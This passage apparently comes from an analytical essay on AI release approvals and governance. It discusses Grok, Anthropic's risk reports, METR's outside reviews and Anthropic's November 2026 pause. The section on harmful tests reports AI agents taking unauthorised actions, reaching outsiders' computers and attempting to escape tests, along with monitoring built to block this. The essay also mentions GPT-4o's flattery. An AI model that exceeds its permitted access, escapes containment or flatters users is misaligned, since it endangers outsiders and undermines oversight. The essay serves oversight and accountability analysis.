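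The new checks also did nothing to stop changes that xAI wanted. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that in July the company told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased, and that users accused the chatbot of a renewed tilt to the right. Requiring a colleague's approval is enough to catch a rogue edit, but the colleague is unlikely to refuse a change that the owner favours.

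### The August risk report and its outside readers

Anthropic published its second Risk Report, covering February to July, in August 2026. Anthropic's own staff write these reports and its officers approve them, so both roles belong to the company that gains from a release.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a section on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. The speed-up matters because faster research leaves less time to understand each new model. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that an overall speed-up above 2 seemed plausible.

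METR's evaluators read the private version and calculated from its figures that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. They suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". At 1.97 times the old speed, a year's progress takes about three days longer than at exactly twice the speed. Anthropic's public sentence was accurate if its central estimate was right, but it gave readers a firmer impression than the company's own staff had.

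In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The dispute was therefore about the warning threshold, and METR did not identify a release that Anthropic should have refused. Five days later, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models.

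This sentence may have been written in good faith, since careful people often avoid claiming that they have reached a round number. But the people who wrote it worked for the company that the threshold would constrain, and the Indian factories' auditors also reported a great many readings just below the limit. In May, METR (2026) had found that the same section of the previous report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion about this risk, and Anthropic prepared a revised version. These reviews improved the evidence, though months after the company had begun to rely on it.

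Anthropic also had some control over what METR could publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that the company could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. It did neither, and its comments led to only minor changes. METR could freely share the main conclusions of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because that evidence might help other developers to speed up.

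The reason for the redactions is legitimate, and METR was allowed to disclose that they had happened, but the public still has to take METR's word for much of the finding. Directors have no excuse for doing the same, because a company can show its own board the complete evidence.

METR supplied evidence about the new model Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. METR (2026) worked without pay, used the model through the same kind of software connection that customers use, and recorded its observations on 23 September. It then drafted a summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text. Working without pay removes one incentive to be lenient, but an evaluator who wants access to the next model still has another.

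### When the test itself does harm

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its AI agents had taken unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company halted outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own tests of them, and paused some training. OpenAI had also paused some of its work over safety concerns.

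These models reached other people's computers before anybody had asked to release them, so release approval came too late to help. To run tests like these, the evaluation lead has to request tools or a network connection that could harm outsiders, so somebody else should approve that access.

Both companies changed their software afterwards, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's new monitoring alerts its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and pauses the activity if they can't resolve the alert within that time. Anthropic's version blocks apparent attempts to escape a test, ends the task and calls a person. The company also cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. These are fail-safe defaults in Saltzer and Schroeder's sense, because the work stops if no one responds.

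Another fault lasted much longer. Anthropic revealed in the August report that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters that screen for dangerous requests. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report, notes that the company then revised its earlier rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

An approver may have received good test results for those filters, but catching a gap in the live system takes regular checks after release. Suppose Anthropic had sent one forbidden request through the live service each week, each with a one in ten chance of hitting the gap. It would more likely than not have found the gap within seven weeks, and the chance of missing it for all eleven months would have been under 1%.

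### Anthropic's pause

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic was slowing down. News reports differ on what stopped. Eadicicco describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) mentions both the training delay and paused launches in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Unlike a delay in training a model that doesn't exist yet, a pause in releases may hold back finished models.

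Amodei wanted the time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. He said no security incident had prompted the decision. The company was moving more than 100 people, including several senior leaders, from building models to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved. It could extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

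This is the best recent counterexample to the view that a chief executive who wants releases will always approve them. The six-week delay was also a sacrifice. Amodei argues that six weeks is a lot when the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and it would be half of a three-month lead. Investors seemed untroubled, since the shares rose about 7% when the market opened, but one morning's price is a poor measure of the harm a delay does.

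The pause is weaker evidence about whether a second approver is necessary. Separation of duties restricts who can let a release go ahead, but anyone with the authority to approve can still hold one back. Amodei could therefore have ordered the same pause even if Anthropic's board also had to agree to every release. A case in which he wanted to launch and somebody else refused would be informative, but no such case is public. None of the steps that Nolan and Lotz describe gives a new person the power to approve or refuse a release.

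Anthropic's earlier policy required it to stop training at a certain level of capability unless it could be sure that the model would be safe. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, and Semafor reports an executive's explanation that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Nine months later, in November, the company stopped unilaterally anyway. Its leaders were therefore more cautious than their own rules required, but they could be less cautious next time.

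Outsiders also cannot tell why a company stops. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Anthropic sometimes, but not always, accepts a short-term disadvantage to do the right thing, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways the public doesn't see. The pause came less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut, while protesters were outside its offices and former allies were criticising it.

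The decision to resume will be more revealing. "Satisfied with its progress" is a loose condition, and the people who judge whether it has been met will be under pressure from rivals who kept going. Anthropic could write down in December which security measures and test results it needs, and have a director sign the list. Otherwise it risks moving the threshold after seeing the result, as the product lead did with the 7.

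Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day waiting period between training a model that advances the frontier and using that model in research to make future models more capable. Amodei proposes perhaps 60 to 90 days for the industry. Fourteen days may be too short, because Anthropic's policy allows 30 days to produce the risk analysis for a new internal deployment. The wait could end before anyone has finished the analysis that is supposed to inform the decision.

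### Launches under another name

The Indian trial was a test, the GPT-4o update was supposed to be "fairly subtle", and the Grok change was an edit to a prompt. Each reached the public with less scrutiny than a new flagship model would normally get. OpenAI was right to conclude that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". If a procedure applies only to releases called launches, people in a hurry will call theirs something else, and they may believe that label is accurate.

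Weak evidence is the other recurring problem. The user ratings for GPT-4o partly measured what training had already rewarded, and Anthropic measured its own acceleration. A second approver would not have corrected either problem without asking where the numbers came from.

None of these accounts describes a named product lead who approved their own release. In two of them, someone went ahead without the required approval, and in the GPT-4o case the company has not said who approved the release. The cases are therefore stronger evidence for locks and named approvers than for any particular choice of approver.

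### How the cases came to light

Users noticed Grok's odd replies within hours and GPT-4o's flattery within days, because both appeared on their screens. The classifier gap took eleven months to surface, and the Indian test took well over a year. Nobody outside the company could have noticed that a risk report described a factor of 1.97 as less than 2. If visible and hidden failures are equally common, but the public learns of nine in ten visible ones and only one in ten hidden ones, then nine in ten known cases will be visible failures. The known cases therefore probably make failures look quicker to spot and easier to undo than they are.

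Differences in openness also distort the picture, since a developer that published nothing would seem to have a cleaner record. Anthropic features heavily in the 2026 cases partly because it publishes long reports and gives METR access. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits the company with revealing alarming facts it did not have to disclose, on the assumption that it isn't leaving out the worst.

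Companies also choose how to describe what they disclose. In a letter to Congress, Anthropic said its agents' intrusions were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of a test, not as evidence of misaligned goals. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin, in a list of criticisms that Mowshowitz reproduces, says Anthropic later retreated from that wording. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the matter better.

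Successful refusals are probably the least visible cases. If a release officer at one of these companies refused a dangerous update, users never saw it, journalists had nothing to report, and the company had no reason to publish an explanation.
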